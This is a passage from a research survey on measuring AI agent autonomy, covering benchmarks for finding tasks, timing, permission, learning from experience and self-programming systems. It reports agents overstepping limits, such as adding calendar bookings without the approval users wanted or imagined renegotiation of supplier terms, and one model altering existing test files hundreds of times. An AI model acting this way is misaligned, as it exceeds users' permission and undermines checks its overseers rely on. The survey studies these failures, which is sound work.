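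PROBE scores each stage. A language model grades the description of the problem, giving full credit if every detail is right, half if only inessential details are wrong, and none if an essential detail is wrong or missing. A wrong action scores zero. The right action earns full credit if the model being tested supplies all the critical details, half if it supplies most of them, and otherwise nothing. In October 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 tied for the best average score on this last stage, at 0.40. Developers have since replaced both models, so the figure is out of date, but the pattern of errors is still informative. Among errors that followed a correct diagnosis, only about a tenth came from choosing the wrong action. Most of the difficulty was in working out what the problem was and in supplying the details of the action.

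Three people each tried 25 cases in a shortened version that contained only summaries of the relevant documents, and they averaged 0.67 on the action. Pasternak and colleagues conclude that much of the difficulty comes from the amount of material. Some of it may also come from debatable answers, since even without irrelevant material, one person scored 0.46 on diagnosis and another 0.86.

PROBE's main weakness is that the model must choose an action from a list, so it cannot propose an equally good response of its own. Only one action is counted as correct for each problem. PROBE also doesn't test whether the model could carry out the action it chooses.

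*AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to do the work as well as find it. The Microsoft researchers simulate six months at a company, with employees, projects, business records and messages that are consistent with one another. From these events they derive 120 tasks belonging to 44 employees. The requests for these tasks are in the employees' emails and chats, mixed with requests that have already been answered, requests addressed to colleagues, and background material.

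The agent, also called AutoBuddy, first gets read-only access to an employee's workspace and lists what appear to be the employee's outstanding tasks. A program matches an item on the list to a real task if the item cites the message containing the request. The agent then attempts each matched task in a new session, and the program compares the workspace before and after. If the agent reports that it sent an email, it gets credit only if the email arrived.

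The results separate discovery from execution. For discovery, recall is the share of real tasks the agent found, and precision is the share of its findings that were real tasks. The execution score covers only the tasks it found, while the end-to-end score covers all real tasks and counts missed ones as zero. Chen and colleagues ran AutoBuddy with 17 language models, whose end-to-end scores ranged from 0.23 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.70 for Claude Opus 5.5.

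Haiku failed to find half of the tasks. The five strongest models missed between three and nine of the 120 and lost most of their credit while doing the work, especially in business systems, where they had to change every record that a policy selected and no others. GPT-6.1 Sol found 99% of the tasks, the most of any model, but came seventh overall because 41% of its attempts ended with a question or a report that it was blocked.

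One failure shows how hard it is to fairly score an agent that asks a question. An employee received two requests from the same colleague on the same day. An email asked for every unsent invoice of 1,500 or more to be sent, whatever its due date, and a chat message asked for the unsent invoices that were overdue. The correct response was to carry out both. GPT-6 Luna treated them as conflicting versions of one request, asked which rule applied, and sent no invoices. It scored zero on both tasks, the same score AutoBuddy gives an agent that sends the wrong invoices. GPT-6 Luna had misread the messages, but in a real office the colleague could have answered in a minute and the invoices would have gone out that day.

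AutoBuddy's larger limitation as a test of the two-part definition is that a colleague has already put into words every request the agent has to recognise. If the agent noticed a problem that nobody had raised and added it to the list, the scoring would count this as a mistake, because the item would be based on background material rather than a request. PROBE comes closer to testing whether a system can find an unstated goal, but it tests execution much less thoroughly.

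### When to act and how far to go

An agent can find the right task and still do it at a bad time or without the permission it needed. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, built Proactivity-Gym to score task choice, timing and permission separately. It has ten scenarios, each covering seven to ten simulated days, in which the agent's actions affect what happens next. Each scenario has three versions of the user, who differ in how much they want the agent to do on its own. For any piece of work, the agent may prepare material without showing it, suggest something for approval, or carry out the work. Some scenarios include an opportunity that has lapsed or that someone has already dealt with, and the right response is to do nothing.

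Agents get three scores. The first, out of 100, measures how well the agent finds and does useful work. The second is the percentage of cases in which the agent put urgent work first and deferred tasks that competed with it for time or computing power. The third is the percentage in which the agent went as far as the user wanted and no further. Claude Opus 5 did best on useful work, with 65.1, but scored only 51.7% on timing and 52.4% on how far to go. The other models scored below 20% on timing. Across all the runs, the useful-work score correlated only weakly with timing (0.31) and how far to go (0.34), so a test that measured only the quality of the work would miss most of the differences in the other two.

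Oh and colleagues also asked language models to rate how far the user would trust the agent. These ratings mostly followed the quality of the work, and Claude Opus 5 got high marks even though it often went further than the user wanted, or not as far. People reacted differently in a study with 30 participants. In one scenario, the user wanted to approve every change to the calendar. Participants trusted the agent when it asked first, but their trust fell when it later added a correct, conflict-free booking without asking. Across scenarios of this kind, a lapse lowered trust by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale, and a return to good behaviour restored 1.27.

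The participants read about fictional users, so the study doesn't establish how people would react to an agent that had changed their own calendar. Ten scenarios is also a small number, and Oh and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning in the main comparison. More reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score for useful work from 50.0 to 58.9, while its trust scores levelled off. Moving Claude Opus 5 from one scaffold to another raised its timing score by about 21 points, so that score depends on the scaffold as well as the model.

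### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) withholds even the objective. Its benchmark is a collection of small video games on a grid of coloured cells. The player has a few keys and may be able to click on a cell, but gets no instructions and must work out by experiment what the actions do and what counts as winning. The foundation calls goal-setting "a cornerstone of autonomy" and lists it among the four abilities the games test, with exploring, building a model of how the game works, and planning. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. To rule out lucky wins, the designers check that a program pressing keys at random for a million steps can't get past any level after the first.

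The score compares the number of actions the agent takes with the number taken by people playing for the first time. According to *VISTA* (2026), a paper on one system for playing the games, an agent gets full credit for a level if it matches the human count, up to 115% if it uses fewer actions, and nothing if it fails to finish. *Schema* (2026), which describes another such system, explains that the penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as a person gets about a quarter of the credit. Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking does not lower the score. The score therefore favours agents that choose informative experiments, such as pressing one key to see which object moves, over agents that try everything.

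People can solve all the games. The best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026, but that figure does not include today's leading models, which came out later.

A low score need not mean that a system failed to identify the goal. For *DiG-bench* (2026), a study of discovery in games, researchers rewrote five of the public games as text, keeping the logic as close to the originals as they could. The study reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five without being given the rules. The copies are not exact, because some of the puzzles are inherently spatial, but the result suggests that seeing and reasoning about the grid account for part of the difficulty.

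ARC-AGI-3 also combines the four abilities it tests into one score, so a poor result does not show which of them failed. The game's designer sets the top-level goal, and the agent has to infer it without being told. In terms of the two-part definition, the agent therefore chooses only its intermediate aims. The score measures those aims only through the number of actions the agent takes to pursue them.

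### Choosing experiments while another agent runs them

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) isolates choice more thoroughly than any of these tests. The benchmark has eight problems in AI research, such as selecting data to train a language model. The system under test, called the Researcher, tries to get the highest score on a problem by designing experiments and interpreting the results. It cannot run code, so it describes each experiment to a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, which carries it out and reports back. A Researcher with good judgement is therefore not at a disadvantage if it programs poorly. Each run ends after 40 hours of use on a single H100, a chip widely used for training AI models, or after 120 hours have passed, whichever comes first.

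Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked through the same coding agent with the same limits and without AI help in designing experiments. The comparison uses the best expert attempt on each problem. The main score, the compute multiplier, is the time the expert took to reach a result divided by the time the model took to reach the same result. If the expert ends a 40-hour run with a result that the model reached after 16 hours, the multiplier is 40/16 = 2.5. If the model needs all 40 hours to reach a result that the expert reached after 10, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. The final figure is a geometric average over runs and problems.

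Claude Opus 5.5 performed best, with a multiplier of 2.3. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there are only eight problems and models do far better on some than on others. Claude's runs cost $282 on average, while an expert's cost $9,123, mostly in salary.

Separating choice from coding could have made the task unnatural, because a researcher who can't see the code may miss something important. Jaffe and Sherburn checked this by letting Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its multiplier was 0.80 when it worked alone and 0.84 when it directed a separate coding agent, a difference well within the margin of error.

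They also tested how well the Researcher could estimate whether an experiment would work, a skill needed to choose sensibly among subgoals. Models had to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and from earlier results in the same run. The best models have closed about half of the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the highest accuracy that random variation would allow.

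The transcripts show some weaknesses in judgement that the headline figure does not reflect. The best human researchers began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake luck for progress. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified, and none of the experts' submissions, contained a component new to the research literature. Most of the competitive submissions combined known methods.

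The Researcher always had a clear measure of progress, which real research often lacks. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and the data for checking results. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057, although with only four problems neither drop was statistically significant. Both models built their own tests, a subgoal nobody had suggested, and a checklist of subgoals would have given them equal credit for it. But Opus 5.0 often used public data chosen to match its prediction of the hidden test's contents, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, which often produced tests that predicted the real score poorly.

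A system can beat the expert on TasteVal, which it can't do when graded against a reference plan. Anthropic's AI Safety Taste Evaluation instead scores a model on whether it prefers the same research proposal as experienced researchers in each of 92 pairs. People agree with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77% of the time. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them, as the agent that opened the shared folder did. TasteVal avoids this by running the experiments, but only because each problem comes with a score that can show within 40 hours which choice was better. TasteVal doesn't test whether a system can pick a problem worth working on.

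### Initiative and its cost

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose the Functional Intentionality Test to judge how far an AI system behaves as if it had intentions, so that organisations can match supervision to the result. One of its five scales, volition, directly rates a system's initiative in starting subtasks and setting intermediate goals when its instructions are incomplete.

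| Volition | Description | How the accounts agent might behave |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only on prompts | Lists the payment as an exception and stops |
| 1 | Fills small gaps | Adds a missing date to the entry |
| 2 | Starts simple subplans or asks for clarification | Asks which supplier received the payment |
| 3 | Launches plans of several steps, or uses tools, independently | Searches the mailbox, writes to the supplier, books an estimate |
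| 4 | Sustains self-directed activity across contexts | Goes on to renegotiate terms with every late supplier |

Chiappetta and Mahari have not yet tried the test on a real system, only on a hypothetical assistant that drafts contracts. They acknowledge that they still need to show that different raters would give the same scores. The overall score is an unweighted average of volition, purpose, foresight, commitment over time and coherence, each scored from 0 to 4. A system that scores 0 on volition and 4 on everything else averages 3.2, which puts it in the second-highest of five levels even though it never starts anything unprompted. For assessing subgoals, the volition score is therefore more useful by itself than as part of the average.

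A high volition score also doesn't indicate good judgement. Renegotiating with every supplier shows more initiative than finding one invoice, but the company didn't ask for it and may not want it. Chiappetta and Mahari recommend more supervision as scores rise, and suggest that developers keep systems at a lower level where the risks justify it. The same behaviour can also score differently on different tests, since asking for clarification earns a 2 for volition but usually loses an agent most of its credit in AutoBuddy.

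Research on human employees also treats initiative as valuable only within limits. *Position* (Kaur, Lyu and Shah, 2026) borrows a model from that research in which a job has a core of prescribed duties, where improvisation is risky, and a surrounding zone of discretion, where mistakes are recoverable and initiative is welcome. Going beyond this zone is overreach, which tends to cause conflict even when the person means well. By this account, a test of subgoal choice must specify how far the agent's discretion extends to distinguish initiative from overreach.

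AutoBuddy's results show how much it matters how a test scores unwanted initiative. Across all runs, the agent listed 1,663 tasks that the employee did not owe. About 60% were requests that somebody had already answered, and 28% were requests addressed to a colleague. These extra tasks lower the precision score but not the end-to-end score, because the agent goes on to attempt only the tasks that match real ones. Grok 4.7 came fourth even though it reopened 68 finished requests per run.

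A simple adjustment is to deduct credit for each unwanted task. In the table below, credit is the end-to-end score multiplied by the number of tasks, 120, and the last column subtracts a quarter of a task for each unwanted one. The quarter is only an illustration.

| Model | Credit for real tasks | Unwanted tasks listed | Credit after the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84 | 12 | 81 |
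| Claude Opus 5 | 82 | 53 | 68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78 | 7 | 77 |
| Grok 4.7 | 76 | 74 | 58 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 65 | 13 | 62 |

GPT-5.6 Sol moves ahead of Claude Opus 5. GPT-6.1 Sol, which often stopped to ask questions, moves ahead of Grok 4.7 once the penalty for an unwanted task exceeds about 18% of the credit for a completed one. The penalty for a question should also equal the time someone takes to answer it, instead of nearly all the credit for the task.

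No single penalty for unwanted tasks will suit every job. If the accounts agent writes a summary that a colleague has already written, somebody loses a minute, but if it pays a supplier twice, the company may spend weeks getting the money back. Testers could measure this difference in a simulated company by letting the agent carry out its unwanted tasks as well as the real ones, then penalising it for the records it changed, the messages people had to read and the payments somebody had to reverse.

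## Adapting behaviour through learning

The other part of the definition is adaptation, which requires experience to change the system's behaviour in a way that helps it reach its goals. People use the word for three different abilities. Suppose the accounts agent runs into difficulties in March.

- The bank's website times out, so the agent waits a minute and tries again. It has coped with a disturbance.
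- An automatic reply reveals that the supplier's office is closed, so the agent turns to the purchase order. It has replanned within a task.
- In April, it writes to the same supplier a week earlier because of the trouble in March. It has learned, because an earlier task improved its work on a later one.

An agent that replans but doesn't learn has only the first two abilities. Tests of "adaptability" don't always measure learning. For example, one scale in Lassiter and Bent's survey, under the heading "learning and adaptation", defines adaptability as recognising that an approach has failed and adjusting the strategy, which is replanning.

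### Coping with disturbances

To measure how well an agent copes, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide its accuracy under disturbance by its normal accuracy and cap the result at 1:

robustness = min(accuracy under disturbance ÷ normal accuracy, 1)

The researchers tested 15 models on general assistant tasks and simulated airline customer service. They made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed field names and data formats much as the bank did, and reworded the instructions. Most models scored near 1 for tool failures and changed formats, but the models' scores still differed when the instructions were reworded. This is surprising, because a reworded request such as "end my plan" should be easier to handle than a tool that has stopped working.

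A poor agent can have a high robustness ratio. An agent whose accuracy falls from 40% to 36% has a ratio of 0.9, while one whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% has a ratio of only 0.75, despite being much more accurate. An agent can also get a high ratio without changing its behaviour, because a program that never reads the disturbed field scores 1. The agent doesn't have to remember the disturbance afterwards either, so a high ratio is not evidence of learning.

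The result also depends on what testers count as success. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) reports on eight models doing scientific tasks with corrupted data and statistical evidence. Their accuracy fell by between 34% and 53%, but their progress through the task steps fell by less than 4%. The models mostly carried on to the end and got the wrong answer, so a test that counted completed steps would have rated them as robust.

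### What changes when an agent learns

An agent built on a language model can store experience in three places: the text in its context, which the model reads at each step; files outside the model, such as notes, scripts and descriptions of skills; and the model's weights, the numbers set by training. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, describes all three with one formula, (θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e). The procedure U uses the experience e to update the weights θ, the agent's state s outside the weights, or both.

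| What changes | How long the change lasts | Main costs | Typical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the context | Until the session ends or the scaffold shortens the text | The model has to process the text again as it works | Summaries lose details; long histories make the model less accurate |
| Stored notes, scripts and skills | Until someone, or the agent, rewrites or deletes them | Writing, checking and finding the right entry | Entries are wrong or out of date, or the agent applies them to the wrong task |
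| Weights | Until further training changes them | Training hardware, and new safety tests after each update | New training damages old skills |

Context is the quickest of these to use, since whatever happened in one task is available in the next, but a bigger context doesn't necessarily help. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) had agents fix up to 40 software problems in a single session. They enlarged the context window from 200,000 tokens to a million so that the agents could keep far more of their history. Accuracy fell for all three models, to between 4.3 and 15.1 points below their accuracy when starting each problem afresh. Shrinking the window on a set of assistant tasks also hurt performance, because the scaffold had to summarise more often and the summaries left things out.

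Stored files last longer, so mistakes in them can affect later tasks. One of Froger and colleagues' agents wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. The agent kept the script in its home directory and reused it in later tasks without checking whether there were more than 130 contacts. Across 1,574 runs, agents whose scripts had a fixed limit of this kind succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for agents whose scripts checked that they had fetched everything. The researchers did not assign the scripts at random, so other differences between the runs may explain part of that gap.

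A correct note can also lower an agent's performance when applied to the wrong kind of task. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), an agent repaired code from several recurring families of problems, and skills it had learned on one family sometimes made it worse at another. When it retrieved only skills from the family it was working on, its average performance rose from 0.713 to 0.816.

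An agent that learns through changes to its weights doesn't need to find the right note, but developers seldom use this method in deployed agents. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), it requires training infrastructure and new evaluation and safety checks for every update. It also risks catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new tasks overwrites what earlier skills depended on. A common way to reduce forgetting is to mix stored examples of old work into the new training. *CLaaS* (2026), a system that trains agents on feedback from their deployment, keeps a store of past experience for this purpose. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that large robot models with broad earlier training forget less than researchers had expected from work on smaller models.

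The two-part definition requires only that experience improve later behaviour, and a note that makes the agent write to a supplier earlier in April meets that condition. Some researchers doubt that keeping notes is enough, which is a reasonable worry about how far notes can take an agent. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) describes stored text as the fast half of learning, which still needs a slow half that turns individual episodes into durable knowledge.

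### The erased-memory control

An agent's results can improve for reasons other than learning. Suppose the accounts agent completes 40% of a set of difficult cases in January and 64% of a similar set in June. The company also runs a second copy on the same cases and wipes its notes, files and conversation history after each one. That copy completes 40% in January and 44% in June. It keeps nothing from one case to the next, so its 4-point gain must come from something else, such as easier cases in June. The improvement due to learning is (64 − 40) − (44 − 40) = 20 points.

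The wipe has to be thorough, because a script left in the home directory also counts as memory. Both copies must also receive the same software updates, and the company needs enough cases. Assuming the results are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point difference runs from about 1 to 39 points with 50 cases in each set, and from about 14 to 26 with 500.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, built a benchmark around this comparison. They divide the gain by the room for improvement that the memoryless copy had left:

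normalised gain = (score with memory − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

In the June example this is 20 ÷ (100 − 44), or about 36%. The tasks contain facts that an agent can discover only by working on them. In one task, the agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews. The column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent loses credit for each exploratory query, so it scores higher if it remembers which unit applies. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

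The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history left in the context, had a normalised gain of 25.4%. More elaborate memory did no better. With GPT-5.4, keeping the full history gave a gain of 20.1% at $18 a run, while ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons, gave 8.6% at $63. Agents often formed a wrong belief early and kept it despite feedback. Developers have since released stronger models, so the scores are dated, but any new memory system still has to outperform keeping the full history to justify its cost.

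Plotting the scores task by task gives two learning curves, one with memory and one without, and their shapes can matter as much as the average gap between them. In sales forecasting, the curve with memory had risen by the third problem and stayed up. In the database task, much of the gap appeared because the copy without memory repeatedly dropped to zero. In a set of epidemiological studies, both curves stayed near zero, so there was almost no learning to measure.

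Asawa and colleagues designed their tasks to reward memory. Froger and colleagues also compared agents with and without memory, but on ordinary tasks that an agent can solve from scratch. With memory, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were on average about as accurate as without it, while DeepSeek v4 Pro was 5.9 points less accurate. All three produced between 20% and 60% less output. Claude and GPT had learned the layout of the code and did not reread familiar files. DeepSeek also made hasty, sweeping edits, and altered existing test files 542 times, compared with 56 without memory. A test would need to score both accuracy and effort to detect the savings and distinguish them from DeepSeek's haste.

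In machine-learning research, memory also improved agents' early progress more than their final solutions. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave five agents series of related modelling problems, with 30 minutes for each. After a quarter of that time, agents that remembered earlier problems led copies without memory by an average of 24 points out of 100. By the deadline, the lead had fallen to 1.2 points. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended with clearly better solutions, by 7.6 points. Memory therefore helps more when time is short, although most of these comparisons rest on a single pair of runs.

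Qin and colleagues added another control that should be used more widely. They had agents write cards summarising what they had learned, then gave some agents the cards from earlier problems in the same series and others the cards from an unrelated series. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the unrelated cards improved the final result about as much as the relevant ones did, perhaps because any set of research notes prompts an agent to work more carefully. With only an erased-memory control, the whole improvement would have looked like learning.

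Many tests lack either control. *Continual Learning Exam* sets 120 professional jobs, each with five assignments that build on one another, and an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. The best of 17 systems, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.67% of the assignments when it could revise a failed submission once. This score is a useful measure of how well an agent sustains a job, but it doesn't show how much the agent learned, because nobody ran the same system with its memory reset before each job.

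### Transfer and forgetting

An agent that learns one kind of task may become better or worse at others. Transfer is the effect of practising one kind of task on success at another, and forgetting is the loss of something already learned. Testers measure both by pausing training at intervals and testing the agent on every kind of task, including those it has not yet practised.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, did this with Gemini 3.6 Flash and three methods that change an agent's stored text or code but not its weights. One method, GEPA, has a model rewrite a section of the agent's instructions based on its results. In one experiment, the agent first practised on 50 requests that lacked some necessary detail, so the right response was to ask the user. It then practised on 50 complete requests, where unnecessary questions lowered its score.

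| Type of request | Success at the start | After practice on incomplete requests | After practice on complete requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 53.8% | 69.3% | 56.3% |
| Complete | 77.3% | about 78.6% | 83.8% |

The agent gained 15.5 points as it learned to ask, then lost 13 of them while learning not to ask. Practice on incomplete requests had almost no effect on its performance on complete ones, so there was little transfer. The final average gain of 4.5 points does not show any of this. An accounts agent could similarly stop querying poorly documented payments after a month of handling well-documented ones.

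Searching a memory for similar past cases didn't solve the problem. ReasoningBank, which retrieves the stored lesson most similar to the current request, lost 8 of the 12.5 points it had gained on incomplete requests, because the two kinds of request look alike and it retrieved lessons from the wrong kind. Averaged over four such experiments, the final gains were 3.7 points for GEPA, 2.5 for ReasoningBank and 1.4 for Meta-Harness. Meta-Harness can also rewrite the code that runs the agent, which is a form of self-programming.

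The forgetting score is biased slightly upward. Chen and colleagues subtract the success rate at the end from the rate just after practice, and count a negative result as zero. Random drops in the final rate therefore count as forgetting, but random rises don't offset them, so an agent that has forgotten nothing will tend to score slightly above zero. They ran each task eight times, which reduces this error but doesn't remove it.

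### Experiments that change the weights

In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared learning in context with learning in weights, using one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 109 tasks. The tasks came from a code repository, a set of apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. The agent made 16 attempts at a time, and only the first 16 at each task, made before it could learn from that task, counted. To update the weights, they used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that strengthens whatever the model did in attempts that scored above their group's average.

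Without any learning, the agent succeeded 28.8% of the time. Keeping past attempts in its context raised this to 49.4%, more than any method that changed only the weights. Combining past attempts with weight training raised it to 51.6%. Agents with only past attempts in their context looked things up less often, but they also tended to skip inspecting the current problem and checking their answer. Training the weights as well restored much of the checking but not the unnecessary lookups.

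Updating weights may work better than learning in context in other settings. Mirtaheri and colleagues cite the CLaaS experiments, in which it did so on a task of following instructions under adversarial conditions. Their own set-up also gave the agent far more practice than most jobs would allow, since an accounts agent, for example, can't send a supplier the same request 16 times to find out which wording works.

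Much simpler feedback can be enough for an agent that stores its lessons as text. *Learning on the Job* tested an agent whose weights stayed fixed and whose only feedback was whether each finished case was right or wrong. Its success rate rose to 1.6 times that of a baseline with a fixed reference library, and to 2.6 times when it also received the correct resolution after each failure. The agent kept most of its stored solutions from one trial to the next, so part of the improvement may come from recalling earlier answers rather than from handling new cases better.

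Developers can also train a model before release to use its experience better. Froger and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model inside long sessions, where each task followed a large amount of earlier work and the model was rewarded partly for how its work on that task affected later ones. On software problems, which were not in the training, working in one continuous session lowered this model's accuracy by 6 points, compared with 21.9 points for the same model trained on isolated tasks. This suggests that ordinary training does too little to develop the skill of handling accumulated experience, although the skill was trained here before deployment, not learned after it.

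### Skill-acquisition efficiency and plasticity

Two more general measures try to define the capacity to learn without tying it to a benchmark. The AI researcher François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), argued that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skill. Roughly, for each task,

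efficiency = skill reached × difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

and the overall score is an average over many tasks. Difficulty of generalising means how far the solution goes beyond anything the training examples would suggest. Chollet expresses prior knowledge and experience as shares of the information that the solution requires. Suppose one agent starts with a fifth of that information and gets another fifth from practice, while another starts with four fifths and also gets a fifth from practice. If they reach the same skill on equally difficult tasks, the less informed agent scores 1.0 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 times as high.

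Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because they rest on a theoretical measure of information that no program can compute in general. It is also hard to know how much of a task was in a language model's training data. In practice, testers use unfamiliar tasks and count something observable, such as actions in ARC-AGI-3's games. The formula also leaves out what the computing costs, whether anyone has a use for the skill, and whether the system keeps it. An agent that learned each new bank format from a single file would count as an efficient learner even if it did bookkeeping poorly because it forgot the format overnight.

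Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, start from a more basic property. An agent's plasticity is how much its observations can influence its actions:

plasticity = the maximum, over a set of environments, of *I*(observations → actions)

The quantity *I*, called generalised directed information, measures for each action in turn how much the observations up to that point reduce our uncertainty about the action, beyond what we already know from the agent's earlier history. Suppose that each day a payment arrives either with or without an invoice, with equal probability. An agent that files the payment when there is an invoice and chases the supplier when there isn't has a plasticity of one bit per day, while an agent that always files the payment scores zero.

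An agent that chases only the suppliers who have already sent invoices also scores one bit. Plasticity in this sense measures how much observations influence actions, whether or not the influence helps, whereas Chen and colleagues use the word for improvement on the tasks an agent is practising. Such influence doesn't require memory, so the fixed accounting script has plasticity too. Testers can get closer to measuring learning by checking how much observations in one period, such as March, influence actions in a later one, such as April. If April's files are unrelated to March's, a script that starts afresh each month scores zero, while an agent with a memory can score more.

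An agent's plasticity is zero in any environment without randomness, because its observations could not have been different. An agent could work out a bank's fixed file format perfectly and still have zero plasticity. Abel and colleagues suggest a variant that measures influence on the agent's internal state, which would avoid this problem when the agent has limited memory. They also prove that an agent cannot maximise both its plasticity and its influence on its surroundings over the same period. They illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms with lights. At one end the lights change at random, so the mouse receives the most new information, and at the other the mouse controls the light completely and so learns nothing from it.

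### When there is nothing to learn

An agent that reads every bank format correctly from the start gains nothing by remembering them. The erased-memory control would show no learning, and Chollet's measure would count its prior knowledge against it. Yet a finance director would prefer it to an agent that makes errors in March and improves by June. This already happens with strong models. In Qin and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 scored 79.9 without memory, and adding memory did not improve its final results. The weaker Sonnet 4.6 scored 70.3 without memory and gained 7.6 points with it. A buyer who ranked the two by gain would pick Sonnet, and a vendor could improve its ranking by starting with a worse model.

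An agent whose training happened to cover the case still arguably shouldn't get full marks for adaptation, because its success reflects its designers' foresight and offers no assurance about cases they didn't foresee. Even training that covers many file formats can't cover a rule that the company adopts next spring, or the fact that one supplier's only bookkeeper is away every August.

A perfect score without memory should therefore leave the learning score blank. Asawa and colleagues' formula is undefined in this case, because it becomes zero divided by zero. To measure learning, a tester needs tasks that depend on facts no training could have included, such as invented company rules that change halfway through. An agent that fails to improve on these tasks should get a low learning score, however good its other work is. A low score matters more in jobs where the facts change often. If they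 change once in three years, someone can write the new rule into the agent's instructions, but if they change every week, updating the instructions becomes a part-time job.

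## Self-programming: systems that rewrite their own code

When an agent learns by keeping notes, its program gets new input, but the code stays as the developers wrote it. Some researchers think an autonomous system should also be able to change its own code. In *Self-Programming* (2009), Nivel and Thórisson argued that the concept of autonomy had been of little use to engineers because it lacked an operational definition, and they proposed self-programming as that definition.

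### Behavioural and structural autonomy

Most systems called autonomous in 2009 selected and tuned goals and behaviours that programmers had written in advance. Nivel and Thórisson call this behavioural autonomy. It works as long as the operator keeps conditions within the designers' specification. To illustrate its limits, they imagine an alien waving its tentacles in front of a Mars rover's cameras. People on Earth would probably notice, but the rover would carry on as before until engineers uploaded new software.

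A rover with structural autonomy would write its own software, including programs for a new mission and the skills it required. Nivel and Thórisson adapted this idea from Francisco Varela's account of living things as networks of processes that keep producing their own components. In a computer, the components are programs that produce or modify other programs. On this view, planning means writing a program and learning means modifying programs to make them work better, so both parts of the two-part definition are forms of programming.

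The system's code falls into three categories:

- Programs act on the world and on the system itself, for example by writing other programs.
- Models describe what each program does, what it needs in order to run and what is likely to follow, and they also describe things in the world. Goals belong in this category.
- States record the past, present and expected condition of the system and the world, including inputs and outputs.

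In the accounts example, the import routine would be a program, the description of the columns it expects would be a model, and the March bank file would be part of the state. When the import fails, the system could use the model to work out which program to rewrite.

Such a system can't start from nothing, so people write its initial code by hand, including basic concepts, models, internal drives, examples of behaviour and some programming skills. The system then improves by experiment. The earlier Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, would rewrite itself only after proving that the change increased its expected utility. Nivel and Thórisson rejected this approach because the proof would need a complete formal description of the machine, including its hardware and operating system, and engineers could not provide one.

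### Ikon Flux and Replicode

Ikon Flux, a prototype self-programming system, has its own programming language because a program has great difficulty working out the purpose of code written for human readers. Its programs are built from 64-byte fragments and all run in parallel. Each program contains a pattern and instructions for producing code. When something in memory matches the pattern, the program writes a new object or changes the settings of an existing one. These settings control how long an object lasts, how readily other programs take it as input, and whether it can run as a program.

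Nivel and Thórisson illustrate learning with Pavlov's dog. The system would record that a bell rings, meat arrives and the dog salivates, and that this sequence helps satisfy hunger. It would then write a program that triggers salivation directly from the bell. Hunger is one of the drives the system uses to judge whether a change is useful.

In 2005 Nivel and Thórisson used Ikon Flux to build Loki, a system that controlled the stage machinery in live theatre. Loki adjusted to the actors and to changes in the script, and ran for 20 days in total with about 300,000 objects in memory. This showed that the design could work reliably in real time. But money and time were short, and they did no formal evaluation. They also protected much of the starting code from rewriting, including the drives. To find out how much the rewriting contributed, they would have had to run the same shows with it switched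 off.

In *Towards a Programming Paradigm for Control Systems*, Nivel and Thórisson later presented Replicode, a language whose learned models also generate subgoals. Each model links two patterns, such as "email the supplier" and "the invoice arrives". After the agent sends the email, the model predicts that the invoice will arrive. If the agent's goal is to get the invoice, the same model produces the subgoal of sending the email. The system simulates the likely outcomes of competing subgoals before committing to any.

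A model's success rate is the share of its predictions that came true. The system multiplies this rate by its confidence in the model's input to get its confidence in the output. If the first input is certain, a chain of three models that are each right 80% of the time gives a confidence of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Long chains of uncertain reasoning therefore have less influence on what the system does.

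The system creates new models using the crude assumption that if one event precedes another, the first caused the second. This produces many false models, which the system deactivates or deletes as their predictions fail. In pilot tests, some of the models captured real causes. The programmer still sets the top-level goals, although the system can ignore the less important ones when resources run short.

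### Two definitions of self-programming

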